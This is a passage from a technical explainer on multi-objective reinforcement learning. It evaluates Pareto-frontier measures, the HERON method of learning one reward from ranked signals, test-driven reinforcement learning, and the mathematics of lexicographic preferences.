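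Even then, a larger hypervolume may not mean a more useful set. In the dam example, one round of training nearly doubled the set's expected utility but raised its hypervolume by only 30%. Hayes and colleagues therefore prefer measures based on utility. *Expected utility* is the score of the best policy in the set, averaged over the utility functions users might have. *Maximum utility loss* is the most that any of those users would lose by choosing from this set instead of the full frontier.

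Both measures depend on which utility functions the designer includes. If every weighted sum is equally likely, the expected utility in the example is 7.5 with or without B. But a user who cares about the smaller of the two values loses 4 points of utility if B is missing. Liu and colleagues define utility as a weighted sum, so policies like B don't raise their expected-utility scores for C-MORL. Röpke and colleagues also tested utility functions that are not weighted sums.

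It is even easier to misread measures of evenness. *MOCHA* reports "spacing", the standard deviation of the distance from each result to its nearest neighbour, where lower is better. A, B and C get a perfect score of 0 because each is 7.2 away from its nearest neighbour, but the score is still 0 without B. A related measure, *sparsity*, is low when neighbouring results are close together, which can mean that all the policies are alike. On a simulated humanoid robot, GPI-LS had a near-perfect sparsity of 0.00 but a hypervolume of only 1.98, compared with 3.43 for C-MORL. A designer should therefore look at the plotted results as well as the scores.

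### Costs and warning signs

The computation needed to cover a frontier rises steeply with the number of signals. Röpke and colleagues prove that IPRO needs at most kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ searches, where d is the number of signals and k is the number of steps into which the tolerance divides each signal's range. With ten steps per signal, the limit is 19 searches for two signals, 271 for three, 3,439 for four and more than 600 million for nine. These are worst cases, but they show why nobody can expect a close approximation of a nine-signal frontier.

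C-MORL avoids this growth by fixing the number of policies that it extends in each round, so its running time rises only in proportion to the number of signals. However, coverage gets thinner as signals are added, because a similar number of policies has to represent a much larger range of trade-offs. Dropping signals that barely conflict, or merging ones that the decision-maker would always trade at the same rate, leaves fewer trade-offs to cover.

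A gap in the plotted frontier may come from a failure of training or from the task itself. Pathare and colleagues found a gap in the middle of their frontier when they simulated the truck without other traffic. Slow policies all ran out of time before reaching the destination, so they had almost the same driver cost, and the one that used the least energy dominated the rest. The gap disappeared when they added traffic. To tell which kind of gap it is, a designer can run a constrained search of the empty region, where repeated failure suggests that no policy exists.

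A policy can score well on some signals because it fails. For example, a truck that crashes after a few seconds uses little energy and little of the driver's time. Pathare and colleagues therefore removed every policy that had a collision in its evaluation. But they ran each policy only five times, and a policy that crashes in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of completing five runs without a crash. A serious application would need far more runs to make this filter reliable.

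A weight-conditioned network can also stop producing the behaviour its weights call for. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) traced one cause to hindsight relabelling, a popular way of reusing training data. After each run, the algorithm replaces the weights it was given with weights that match the result it achieved. Suppose a hopping robot is given weights that favour speed but falls over after a brief shuffle. The relabelled data present that shuffle as the correct response to some other set of weights. After many such falls, the network has trained mostly on a narrow cluster of weights and behaves much the same whatever the user requests.

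Across 36 combinations of algorithm and task, relabelling made results worse in 19 and better in only one. Bonin and colleagues also measured the share of weight settings for which the policy delivered less than 90% of the utility it achieved without relabelling. A simple fix is to blend the requested weights with the achieved ones, in a ratio of three to one, instead of replacing them outright. This cut the share from 69% to 6% and brought 16 of the 19 worsened cases back to normal.

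A separate bug affects any signal recorded as a negative number, such as fuel use or queue length. The standard relabelling formula turns negative values into zero before computing the new weights. A signal that is always negative therefore gets a weight of zero in every relabelled example, so the network never learns from those examples what to do when the user cares about that signal. Rescaling each signal using its lowest and highest values solved most of this problem.

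A designer can test for such failures by raising the weight on each signal in turn, leaving the others unchanged, and plotting the return on that signal. The return should not fall as the weight rises. If it did, the old policy would score higher than the new one even under the new weights, so the new one could not be the best. A drop larger than the normal variation between runs therefore shows that training has failed for at least some weights. A flat line across a signal's whole range suggests that the network is ignoring the weight, provided single-signal training showed that better results were possible.

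### Learning the signals from comparisons

The methods above need measurable signals. Some goals, such as the comfort of a ride, are easier to judge by comparing examples than to measure. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) is an early overview connecting preference-based and multi-objective methods. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) combine the two in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They use preference data to train a reward model with several outputs, and prove that this model can guide training towards policies on the Pareto frontier.

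A reward model with several outputs can use the same Bradley-Terry formula as one with a single output. For example, passengers might compare two recorded rides, counting comfort twice as much as speed. Training then adjusts the model until the weighted sum of its outputs predicts their choices. If all the comparisons used the same weights, the model could learn only that weighted sum. Comparisons under different weights make it possible to learn comfort and speed separately, and a frontier-finding algorithm can then use the two outputs as ordinary reward signals.

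Learning a reward from comparisons therefore does not commit a designer to a single policy. HERON produces one policy because its comparisons all follow the same fixed order of importance.

The proof by Mu, Luan and Jia assumes that preferences are symmetric, consistent and transitive, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers ride X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A group's majority preferences can violate this even if every member's preferences satisfy it. If three passengers rank the rides X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, so a designer who collects comparisons from several people should check whether those people disagree before merging their answers.

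## Training one reward model from ranked signals

HERON needs the same records as a search for the frontier, a list of signal values at every step, plus a person's order of importance. It then works in seven steps:

1. A person ranks the signals and either chooses a margin for each one or accepts the default.
2. The current policy runs and produces trajectories.
3. A program takes pairs of trajectories and compares the totals on the top signal. If they differ by more than the margin, the higher total wins. Otherwise the program moves down to the next signal.
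4. The program discards any pair that ties on every signal.
5. A reward model learns to predict the winners.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model.
7. The improved policy produces fresh trajectories, and steps 3 to 6 repeat.

Step 4 loses little. Bukharin and colleagues found that keeping the full ties had a negligible effect on training.

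### Three trajectories at a junction

Suppose a traffic controller produces three trajectories. The city ranks queue length first, waiting time second and throughput third, with margins of 3, 5 and 2. Queue length and waiting time are negated so that higher values are better.

| Trajectory | −Queue | −Wait | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −12 | −40 | 18 |
| Q | −13 | −30 | 17 |
| R | −20 | −25 | 22 |

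- Q beats P. Their queues differ by only 1, which counts as a tie, and Q's wait is shorter by 10.
- P beats R, because its queue is shorter by 8.
- Q beats R, because its queue is shorter by 7.

R has the best wait and throughput but loses both of its comparisons. A weighted sum with equal weights would put R first, with a total of −23 against −26 for Q and −34 for P. A fourth trajectory with values (−14, −32, 18) would be within the margin of Q on all three signals, so the program would discard that pair.

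The reward model now needs scores that fit the three labels. Suppose that partway through training it gives Q 1.0, P 0.2 and R −0.9. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the differences into probabilities and penalties:

| Label | Score difference | Probability given to the winner | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q over P | 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 |
| P over R | 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Q over R | 1.9 | 87% | 0.14 |

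The average penalty, or loss, is about 0.27. A model that gave all three the same score would have a loss of 0.69.

The reward model scores each action in each situation, and a trajectory's score is the discounted sum of those scores. The policy therefore gets feedback at every step, although the labels apply to whole trajectories. A designer can also start from a network already trained on related data, such as a language model trained on code.

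### What the labels leave open

A label records which trajectory won but not by how much. Winning with a queue shorter by 8 and winning narrowly on the third signal both count as one win. Bukharin and colleagues suggest treating wins on more important signals as stronger preferences, but leave that to future work. For code generation, they rescale the finished reward instead.

The distances between scores therefore come from the fitting process, which doesn't fix their size. Doubling all three scores in the example cuts the loss from 0.27 to 0.10, and doubling them again cuts it further. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026), a paper on training image generators, notes that this kind of loss can keep falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, so it sets no finite target for the reward. In practice, conflicting labels and a limited number of training steps keep the scores from growing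 without limit.

The distances between scores matter because training maximises the policy's average score. Suppose one policy always produces P, while another produces Q or R with equal probability. Under the scores above, the first policy averages 0.2 and the second 0.05, so training favours the first. If P's score were −0.5 instead, the scores would still fit all three labels and the loss would be 0.28, almost the same as before, but training would favour the second policy. The city's ranking doesn't show which of these policies the city would prefer.

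### Choosing the margins

Changing only the queue margin is enough to make any of the three trajectories the best:

| Queue margin | P against Q | P against R | Q against R | Best trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | P | Q | P |
| 3 | Q | P | Q | Q |
| 10 | Q | R | R | R |

With a margin of 0, queue length decides everything. With a margin of 10, it decides nothing, and R wins on the lesser signals. (A margin of 7 gives a cycle, with no best trajectory at all.)

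By default, Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to one standard deviation of the signal over the collected trajectories. For P, Q and R, the standard deviations are about 3.6, 6.2 and 2.2, which give the same labels as margins of 3, 5 and 2. This default does not depend on units. Measuring the queue in metres instead of vehicles would multiply the differences and the margin by the same factor, so every label would stay the same. A weighted sum would need a new weight.

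A rough calculation shows how much influence the default gives each signal. If a signal's values follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen trajectories differ by less than one standard deviation about 52% of the time, so the top signal decides the other 48% of pairs. If the signals are also independent, the second decides 25% and the third 13%, and with only three signals the program discards the remaining 14%. Real signals are usually correlated, so the shares vary. In their traffic task, Bukharin and colleagues found that each level decided a broadly similar share, which they take as support for the default. This result shows that every signal had some influence, but a city that cares far more about queues than anything else may not want its sixth signal to decide as many pairs as its first.

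They also tested other margins and report that values from zero to two standard deviations work well. Rankings differ greatly across that range. The top signal decides nearly every pair at a margin of zero, if it varies continuously, but only about 16% of pairs at two standard deviations, under the same bell-curve assumption. If performance holds up across the whole range, the signals in that test probably improved together, or the score used to judge the policies didn't depend much on which signal came first. The result is reassuring for similar tasks, but it is weak evidence for tasks where the signals conflict sharply.

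The default margin is based on the standard deviation, which measures how much trajectories vary, not how much difference the decision-maker would notice. A poor early policy may produce queues of 5 to 60 vehicles, making the margin so wide that a difference of 15 counts as a tie. If the designer recalculates the margin as the policy improves and its results vary less, a difference of one vehicle may eventually decide which trajectory ranks higher. A designer who has already decided how large a loss on the top signal is negligible should use that amount as the margin. The method allows this, although the published experiments all use the default.

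### Signals of equal rank

In the junction example, suppose the program randomly swaps the order of two nearly equal signals, putting queue first in half of the comparisons and wait first in the other half. Q still beats both P and R every time. But P beats R when queue comes first and loses when wait comes first, so the labels for that pair are split evenly. The loss is then lowest when P and R have equal scores.

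The probability of swapping works much like a weight. If queue came first 80% of the time, P would win 80% of its comparisons with R, and the best-fitting score difference would be log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4. A designer who uses the swap for anything other than exact equality must therefore still choose a number. Bukharin and colleagues describe the swap as a feasible extension but report no experiment with it.

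### Repeating the process with fresh trajectories

The first batch of trajectories can come from a policy trained to imitate experts, a policy trained on a hand-written reward, or one that acts at random. A random policy produces mostly bad trajectories, so the reward model learns to tell terrible behaviour from poor behaviour. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that the reward model has never scored.

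Bukharin and colleagues plotted the reward model's accuracy during training and found a sharp drop at step 1,000, when the data switched from random behaviour to a trained policy's behaviour. They therefore retrain the model on new comparisons as the policy improves. In simple control tasks, they retrained it every 400 steps. For traffic lights, they retrained it less and less often, since the policy changes most at the beginning. For code generation, where expert programs were available to imitate, they trained the reward model once.

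### Training without a reward model

For language models, HERON can skip the reward model by using *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains, DPO rewrites the Bradley-Terry formula so that the policy's own probabilities supply the scores:

score = β × log(new probability of the response ÷ original probability)

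A term that depends only on the prompt cancels out when both responses answer the same prompt. The constant β controls how far the new policy may drift from the original, with smaller values allowing more drift. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the winning response and halved that of the losing one. The score difference is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, so the formula gives the winner only a 53% chance of being preferred, and training would keep raising its probability relative to the loser's.

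The combination, HERON-DPO, still labels pairs by going down the ranked list, but saves computation by training the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model. It suits tasks in which the policy gives one complete response to a prompt and the response doesn't affect the next prompt. In traffic-light control, each light change affects the traffic the controller faces next, so HERON needs the reward model there.

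### Results on simulated robots

Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on four simulated control tasks whose signals have no obvious order. The signals include progress towards a goal, power use, and whether the robot's joints are at their limits. Each task also comes with a "true" reward, which the researchers used to score every policy, so that they could compare HERON with training on the true reward itself:

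| Training reward | Ant | Hopper | Cheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Weighted sum | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| HERON | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

HERON scored higher than the weighted sum in every column, but only its lead on Ant is convincing. On Cheetah the difference is 0.01, with a reported spread of 0.04 for both methods, and on Hopper the spreads also overlap. HERON fell short most clearly on Cheetah, where it reached only about two thirds of the score obtained with the true reward.

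The weighted sum did equally badly on Cheetah, even though the true reward is itself a weighted sum. With the right signals and weights, the baseline would have matched the true reward exactly. But the researchers only tried making each signal's weight a fixed multiple of the weight ranked above it, with eight multiples from 0.3 to 1. Cheetah has two signals in this setup, progress and power use, so the weight on power use was never less than 30% of the weight on progress (after rescaling both signals). The experiment therefore shows that HERON can match or beat a small family of weighted sums, but not that it can match the best one.

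Restricting the weights in this way gave the baseline the same ranking as HERON, which makes the comparison fairer in one respect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Weak Preference Feedback* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, also tested HERON on a pendulum and on a car that has to climb a hill. For these tasks, it ranked the signals by the size of their weights in the true reward. HERON performed about as well as training on the true reward, but a designer with a new task would not have those weights to rank by.

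Bukharin and colleagues also compared HERON on the pendulum with a simulated human judge that always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward. HERON did as well as this judge, though they warn that results may differ on other tasks. If the measured signals miss something important, no ranking of them can make up for it. In such cases, they recommend human feedback in the 2023 version, despite its cost. They also suggest ranking human judgement first and using cheap automatic checks, such as unit tests or grammar checkers, to break ties.

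### Results on a language model

The largest reported gain outside traffic control comes from a language model. Bukharin and colleagues trained Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on five qualities. They ranked correctness first, then helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and trained with HERON-DPO. The two baselines used weighted sums of the same ratings. Three reward models and Claude 3 Sonnet then judged how often each trained model's responses beat those of the starting model:

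| Training method | RLHF-Flow | PairRM | Eurus-7B | Claude 3 Sonnet | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 54.7% | 58.5% | 53.7% | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted sum, shrinking weights | 59.2% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| HERON-DPO | 66.2% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 63.8% | 64.6% |

The four HERON figures average 64.1%, so the reported 64.6% seems to be a small error. Either way, HERON led by about 7 percentage points overall and was ahead with every judge.

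Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a ranking captures human principles better than a weighted sum does. But HERON's gain could come from the ranking, the optimiser or both, because HERON used DPO while both baselines used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that samples responses and makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, DPO is more stable and needs less tuning, but a well-tuned algorithm with an explicit reward model can outperform it. All three models trained with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, and those settings may have suited DPO better.

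It would be easy to run a fairer test by training one model with DPO on HERON's labels and another with DPO on labels from a weighted sum, where the response with the higher sum wins. The labelling rule would then be the only difference.

The judging may also have helped HERON a little, because the researchers asked Claude to pick the most correct, helpful and harmless response, and correctness and helpfulness are the top two signals in HERON's ranking. But the other three judges are general-purpose reward models, and HERON's lead was just as clear with two of them.

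### Running cost

On average, HERON takes 25% longer to train than a weighted sum. Almost all of the extra time goes into training the reward model, because labelling is fast and most reinforcement learning algorithms collect trajectories anyway.

The figure covers a single training run. If the designer has to try a second set of weights, the weighted sum takes 2 units of training time, compared with HERON's 1.25. Trying all eight shrink factors from the robot experiments would take 8 units. HERON loses this advantage if the designer has to try several rankings or margins, since each attempt needs new labels, a new reward model and a new policy. Bukharin and colleagues measured the number of attempts only for traffic lights, where the weighted sum needed far more than HERON.

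### Passing tests instead of ranking signals

Some decision-makers care more about reaching a minimum level on each signal than about giving one signal priority. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, AAAI 2026) proposes a method for this case that is closely related to HERON. The method is based on *satisficing*, which means looking for a solution that is good enough in every respect. A driver, for example, wants to arrive safely, comfortably and within a certain time, but doesn't need the shortest possible journey.

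The designer writes two kinds of test for a whole trajectory. A *pass-fail test* checks whether the trajectory meets a requirement, and an *indicative test* measures how close it came. For a simulated two-legged robot that has to run, the pass-fail tests require the torso to stay upright, its height to stay above 1.2 and its average speed to reach 8. The indicative tests count the time steps with acceptable posture and height, and measure the speed.

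A program then compares two trajectories as follows:

1. If both pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests wins.
3. If they pass the same number, the program goes through the pass-fail tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates. The first test that only one of them passes decides.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, the program compares their indicative results, starting with the one that training has improved least so far.

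For example, a slow run that stays upright and tall passes two tests. It beats a faster run that passes only one because it crouches and is still too slow.

Both methods go down a list until something separates the two trajectories. HERON's user ranks the signals, but here the designer sets thresholds, and the order comes from the training history and can change as training proceeds. Two trajectories that pass every test are tied, so the comparison doesn't reward improving a signal beyond its threshold. The drawback is that all pass-fail tests count equally in step 2. A trajectory that fails a safety test but passes two comfort tests would beat one that passes only the safety test. Yu and colleagues note that designers can change this priority to suit the task.

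The learning stage also differs from HERON's. A neural network, the *return function*, turns the indicative results into one number for the whole trajectory, and is trained on the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. A second network then learns a reward for each step, so that the rewards along a trajectory add up to the predicted return. Ties stay in the data, with each trajectory given a 50% chance of winning. A penalty discourages the returns from changing too much in one update. Without it, the returns grew uncontrollably and training became unstable, because the loss sets no finite target for them.

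Yu and colleagues also tried learning the step-by-step reward directly from the comparisons, as HERON does. Training was again less stable and the policies were worse. They blame the repeated rescaling that was required because their direct version limited the network's output to a fixed range. The result suggests a possible problem with HERON's design, but they did not test HERON itself.

They prove that their approach moves a policy closer to passing every test, or at least no further away, if the return function never gives a lower return to a trajectory that is closer to passing. The proof covers a family of algorithms that also reward the policy for keeping its actions varied. In practice the distance to passing is unknown, and the comparison steps only estimate which trajectory is closer. The theorem therefore explains why a good comparison rule would work, but it doesn't prove that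 this rule is good.

### Results of test-driven training

Yu and colleagues compared their method with the hand-written rewards of the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They tested two variants, which limit the penalty on the return function in different ways. The extended version of *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives these results for the running robot, where "early stop" and "gradient norm" are the two variants:

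| Measurement | Target | Hand-written reward | Early stop | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Torso height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |

The policy trained on the hand-written reward ran in a crouch. That reward gives standing height three times the weight of uprightness, but the policy met the uprightness target and missed the height target. The test-driven policies met both targets and were slightly slower. None of the three policies reached the target speed.

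The method did slightly better on speed than the hand-written reward in two other tasks. A simulated cheetah reached 9.56 and 9.88 with the two variants, against 9.44 with the hand-written reward, and a four-legged robot reached 4.00 and 4.56, against 3.95. The extended version's results list a target of 10 for the cheetah and 5 for the four-legged robot, which every policy missed, but its description of the tests swaps the two numbers. With a target of 5, all the cheetah policies would have passed.

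Test-driven training was slower at first because the reward had to be learned along with the policy. On the running robot, its measurements fluctuated more within a run, probably because the tests apply to whole trajectories rather than single steps. With a different learning algorithm, PPO, it matched the hand-written reward on some tasks and fell well short on others.

Adding a requirement was easy, however. When Yu and colleagues added a test for a maximum torso height of at least 1.5, the robot learned to jump as it ran. They didn't have to rebalance the existing tests, as they probably would have if they had used weights.

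Thresholds still involve trade-offs. With the speed target at 8, raising the required uprightness from 0.9 to 0.99 cut the speed from 7.34 to 5.55:

| Required uprightness | Speed achieved |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7.34 |
| 0.95 | 7.27 |
| 0.98 | 6.31 |
| 0.99 | 5.55 |

The main comparison reported a speed of 6.78 for the same thresholds as the first row, so small differences between rows mean little, but the overall decline is too large to dismiss. The rows trace part of the trade-off between posture and speed, much as a constrained search for the frontier would, and each row requires its own training run. Without such a table, a designer who sets thresholds is guessing at the trade-off, as is one who sets weights.

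### Missing comparisons

Researchers have compared HERON with weighted sums, the tasks' own rewards, hand-written rewards for code, and ensembles. An ensemble trains one policy per signal and combines the policies' preferred actions by a weighted vote. In the 2023 tests, ensembles did poorly on every task where they were tried, because the policies trained on less important signals learned little that was useful for the task.

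None of the methods compared with HERON searches for a Pareto frontier or optimises the signals in lexicographic order. Bukharin and colleagues argue that a weighted sum is the most suitable baseline when a designer has only some signals and some knowledge about them, but lexicographic reinforcement learning needs nothing more. Skalse and colleagues published lexicographic algorithms in 2022, a year before the first version of HERON, that take almost the same inputs: signals, an order and a tolerance for each level. Their method doesn't merge the signals into one reward, so testing it against HERON would show whether the learned reward model adds anything to the ranking.

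*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) uses a decision-maker's preferences to infer several rewards and their order of priority, instead of a single reward. A lower reward matters only when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options on every reward above it. HERON starts with the order and compresses it into a single score, so the score no longer shows the order.

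A frontier search would show how much HERON's policy lost on the lower-ranked signals and whether doing slightly worse on the top signal would have recovered it. The 2023 version suggests extending HERON to learn one policy for every possible ranking, as multi-objective methods do for every set of weights. Six signals have 720 rankings, and covering all of them might still miss balanced policies such as B in the four-policy example.

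In their work on test-driven reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues cite HERON as related work, but their experiments compare only their own variants and the benchmark's hand-written rewards. The two methods have no results on a common task, so a designer has to choose between a ranking and a set of thresholds based on which better describes the decision-maker's priorities.

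## What one ranked reward loses, and the option of keeping rewards separate

Ranking signals in a strict order of importance can produce a lopsided policy, such as A (10, 0) in the four-policy example, but no other policy could do better on one signal without doing worse on another. HERON's labels have a similar property, but its reward model may not.

### What the ranking guarantees

If a policy L is the best in lexicographic order, no other policy dominates it, so its result lies on the Pareto frontier. Suppose some policy M did dominate L. M would be at least as good as L on every signal and better on at least one. M would therefore be better on the highest-ranked signal on which they differ, and the lexicographic order would put M above L, contradicting the assumption that L is the best.

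The proof needs exact comparisons. With a tolerance of 6 on the first signal, policies with returns of (10, 5) and (7, 5) both pass the first comparison and then tie on the second, so a method could return the worse policy, (7, 5). Breaking such ties with a second, strict comparison solves the problem.

HERON's program labels a trajectory as preferred only if it scores higher than the other by more than the margin on some signal. A dominated trajectory doesn't score higher on any signal, so it never gets that label. The program either labels the better trajectory as preferred or, if no signal differs by more than the margin, discards the pair.

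The trained reward model has no such guarantee. Suppose trajectory U dominates V, but by less than the margin on every signal, so the program discards the pair. If U's only other comparison was a loss to an excellent trajectory, and V's was a win over a terrible one, the labels don't determine whether U or V ranks higher, and the model may score V higher. The network also scores situations and actions rather than signal totals, and its training doesn't ensure that a better signal value leads to a higher score. A designer can check for this by collecting pairs in which one trajectory dominates the other, including the discarded pairs, and counting how often the model scores the dominated trajectory higher.

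### How much of a ranking fits into one number

If the signals can take only finitely many values, a weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking exactly. With two signals, this works if the weight on the first exceeds the range of the second divided by the smallest gap between values of the first. In the four-policy example, the second signal has a range of 10 and the closest values of the first are 1 apart, so a weight of 11 is large enough. A, B, D and C then score 110, 48, 36 and 10, which matches their lexicographic order. With a weight of 2, C would score 10 and D only 9, although D is higher on the first signal.

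The weights grow quickly with each added signal. For six signals that each take whole values from 0 to 99, the same reasoning gives weights of 1, 100, 10,000 and so on up to 10 billion. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning hold about seven significant digits, so the computer would round away the lowest-ranked signals.

If the signals vary continuously, no weights can reproduce the strict ranking, and neither can any other formula that produces one real number. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic counterexample in 1954. Suppose a score reproduces the strict ranking of two signals that both run from 0 to 1. For every value x of the first signal, (x, 1) must score higher than (x, 0), which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, because every outcome with the higher x scores above every outcome with the lower one. Each gap contains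 at least one fraction, so each x would have a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

Instruments round their readings, so in principle a designer could avoid this result by using enormous weights, but a neural network is unlikely to learn such a score. Under a strict ranking, (0.5 + d, 0) beats (0.5, 1) for every positive d. If the network's score follows this ranking and changes continuously with the signals, then as d shrinks to zero, (0.5, 0) must score at least as high as (0.5, 1), although it is plainly worse. With a continuous score, therefore, a large enough gain on a lower signal always outweighs some small loss on the top one, at an exchange rate that nobody chose.

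### Cycles caused by margins

Margins bring a different problem. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this kind, which he called *lexicographic semiorders*, and showed that they can produce circular preferences. Take three trajectories, with a margin of 2 on the first signal and 1 on the second:

| Trajectory | First signal | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 4 |
| Y | 1.5 | 2 |
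| Z | 3 | 0 |

- X beats Y. They differ by 1.5 on the first signal, which counts as a tie, and X leads by 2 on the second.
- Y beats Z for the same reasons.
- Z beats X, because it leads by 3 on the first signal.

If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model fits these labels best by giving all three trajectories the same score. The winners' leads are X − Y, Y − Z and Z − X, which always add up to zero. Any lead above zero therefore requires another below zero, and a negative lead raises the penalty by more than a positive lead of the same size lowers it. For example, leads of 1, 0 and −1 give penalties of 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31, which average 0.77. Equal scores give an average of 0.69, the lowest possible.

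The policy then has no incentive to favor any of the three, although every label recorded a clear preference. If the pairs are unevenly represented, the order of the scores depends on which trajectories the policy happened to produce. For example, if the comparison of X and Y appears twice as often as each of the others, the best fit puts X first, 0.42 above Z and 0.84 above Y, even though Z beats X in every direct comparison.

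A designer can look for cycles by labelling all three pairs in many randomly chosen groups of three. If cycles are common, the designer can remove them by setting the margins to zero, because a strict ranking is never circular. Rounding each signal into fixed bands and ranking the bands strictly also removes cycles, although two nearly equal values can then fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

Another solution is to measure the tolerance from the best available result instead of between pairs, as Skalse and colleagues do for whole policies. In this example, a tolerance of 2 keeps every trajectory that scores at least 1 on the first signal. Y and Z remain, and Y wins on the second signal. This procedure always produces an answer, but the answer can change when a new trajectory is added. A fourth trajectory that scores 4 on the first signal would eliminate Y, even if the new trajectory did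 not win.

### Order without size

HERON's labels don't record the size of a win, so they can rank policies wrongly when results vary. Suppose there is only one signal, and a risky policy scores 10 in 40% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while a steady policy always scores 3. The risky policy has the higher mean, 4 against 3, but the steady one wins 60% of the comparisons, provided the margin is less than 3. The labels can therefore rank a policy above one that dominates it on average results, even though they never rank a trajectory above one that dominates it.

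The reward model can pass this preference on to training. If each pair of outcomes appears equally often, the best fit puts 3 halfway between 0 and 10, because nothing in the labels makes one gap wider than the other. If an outcome of 0 scores 0 and an outcome of 10 scores 1, the steady policy averages 0.5 and the risky one 0.4, so training favours the steady policy.

The default margin reverses this result. If each policy supplies half the trajectories, the standard deviation is 3.5, so outcomes of 3 and 0 count as a tie. The program discards those pairs, and the risky policy wins every remaining comparison. The margin can therefore determine whether the learned reward favours the policy with the higher mean, even though it has nothing to do with the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

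Because the method ignores size, it is also insensitive to scale. If the 10 became 1,000, the risky policy's mean would rise to 400, but with the same margin every label would stay the same. That is harmful if the extra 990 is real, but helpful if it comes from a faulty sensor. Bukharin and colleagues give the practical example of a rush hour that suddenly doubles the traffic. With a weighted sum, the whole reward would grow, which acts like a sudden increase in the learning rate, and signals that had doubled would gain influence over those that had not. HERON's labels would stay the same, as long as the margins grew in proportion to the signals.

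A designer who cares about the size of successes should therefore compare the finished policies' average signal values, and not just their win rates.

### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers still dispute the reward hypothesis, the view that one reward can express every goal. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman cite works on both sides in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025). David Silver and co-authors support the hypothesis in *Reward is Enough* (2021). Peter Vamplew and co-authors reply in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022) that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour when safety is critical.

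The case for a single reward has a mathematical basis. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. Under the first three axioms, the person can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and ignores whatever two gambles have in common when choosing between them. The fourth axiom, continuity, requires that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good as Q.

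A strict ranking violates only continuity. Suppose a passenger considers a crash infinitely bad. Any trip with a risk of a crash is then worse than any safe trip, so no nonzero probability of a crash makes a fast, risky trip exactly as good as a slow, safe one. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that such preferences can still be represented by a list of numbers compared lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to decisions made over time. With one infinitely bad outcome, the list needs only two numbers, first the probability of avoiding that outcome and then the expected reward if the learner avoids it.

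They also find that strict rankings are easier to handle than constraints in one respect. When there are finitely many situations and actions and later rewards are discounted, some policy is best from every starting point and never acts at random. With a constraint such as "keep the risk below 1%", the best policy may have to act at random and may depend on where the learner starts.

Defenders of a single reward can still argue that the exceptions rarely matter. Shakerinava and colleagues say that goals which cannot be traded off may be less common in practice, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The reasoning about finite outcomes also supports this argument, because a task with finitely many situations and actions has only finitely many fixed, non-random policies, so large enough weights would make the lexicographic winner the best of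 them. But nobody knows in advance how large the weights must be.

In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue for keeping objectives separate. A commenter objects that once a function combines the values into one number, the learner is doing ordinary single-reward learning with a more complicated objective. The commenter still sees two advantages in separate values: people can inspect them, and people can change how they are combined while the system is running. HERON gives up both advantages. Its designer can log the signals from finished runs, but separate value estimates also predict how each signal would respond to actions the learner has not yet taken.

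Smith and colleagues do not favour giving safety strict priority over performance, however. In a toy problem called BreakableBottles, their agent learned faster when it traded the two off flexibly and cautiously than when it had to meet a safety threshold before pursuing performance. They also warn that objectives need some common scale, or one can dominate the rest.

### Optimising the rewards in order

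If a decision-maker wants a strict ranking, the designer can keep the rewards separate and optimise them in order of priority. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári published an early algorithm for this in 1998. Skalse and colleagues describe it as a special case of one of their own algorithms, with the tolerance set to zero.

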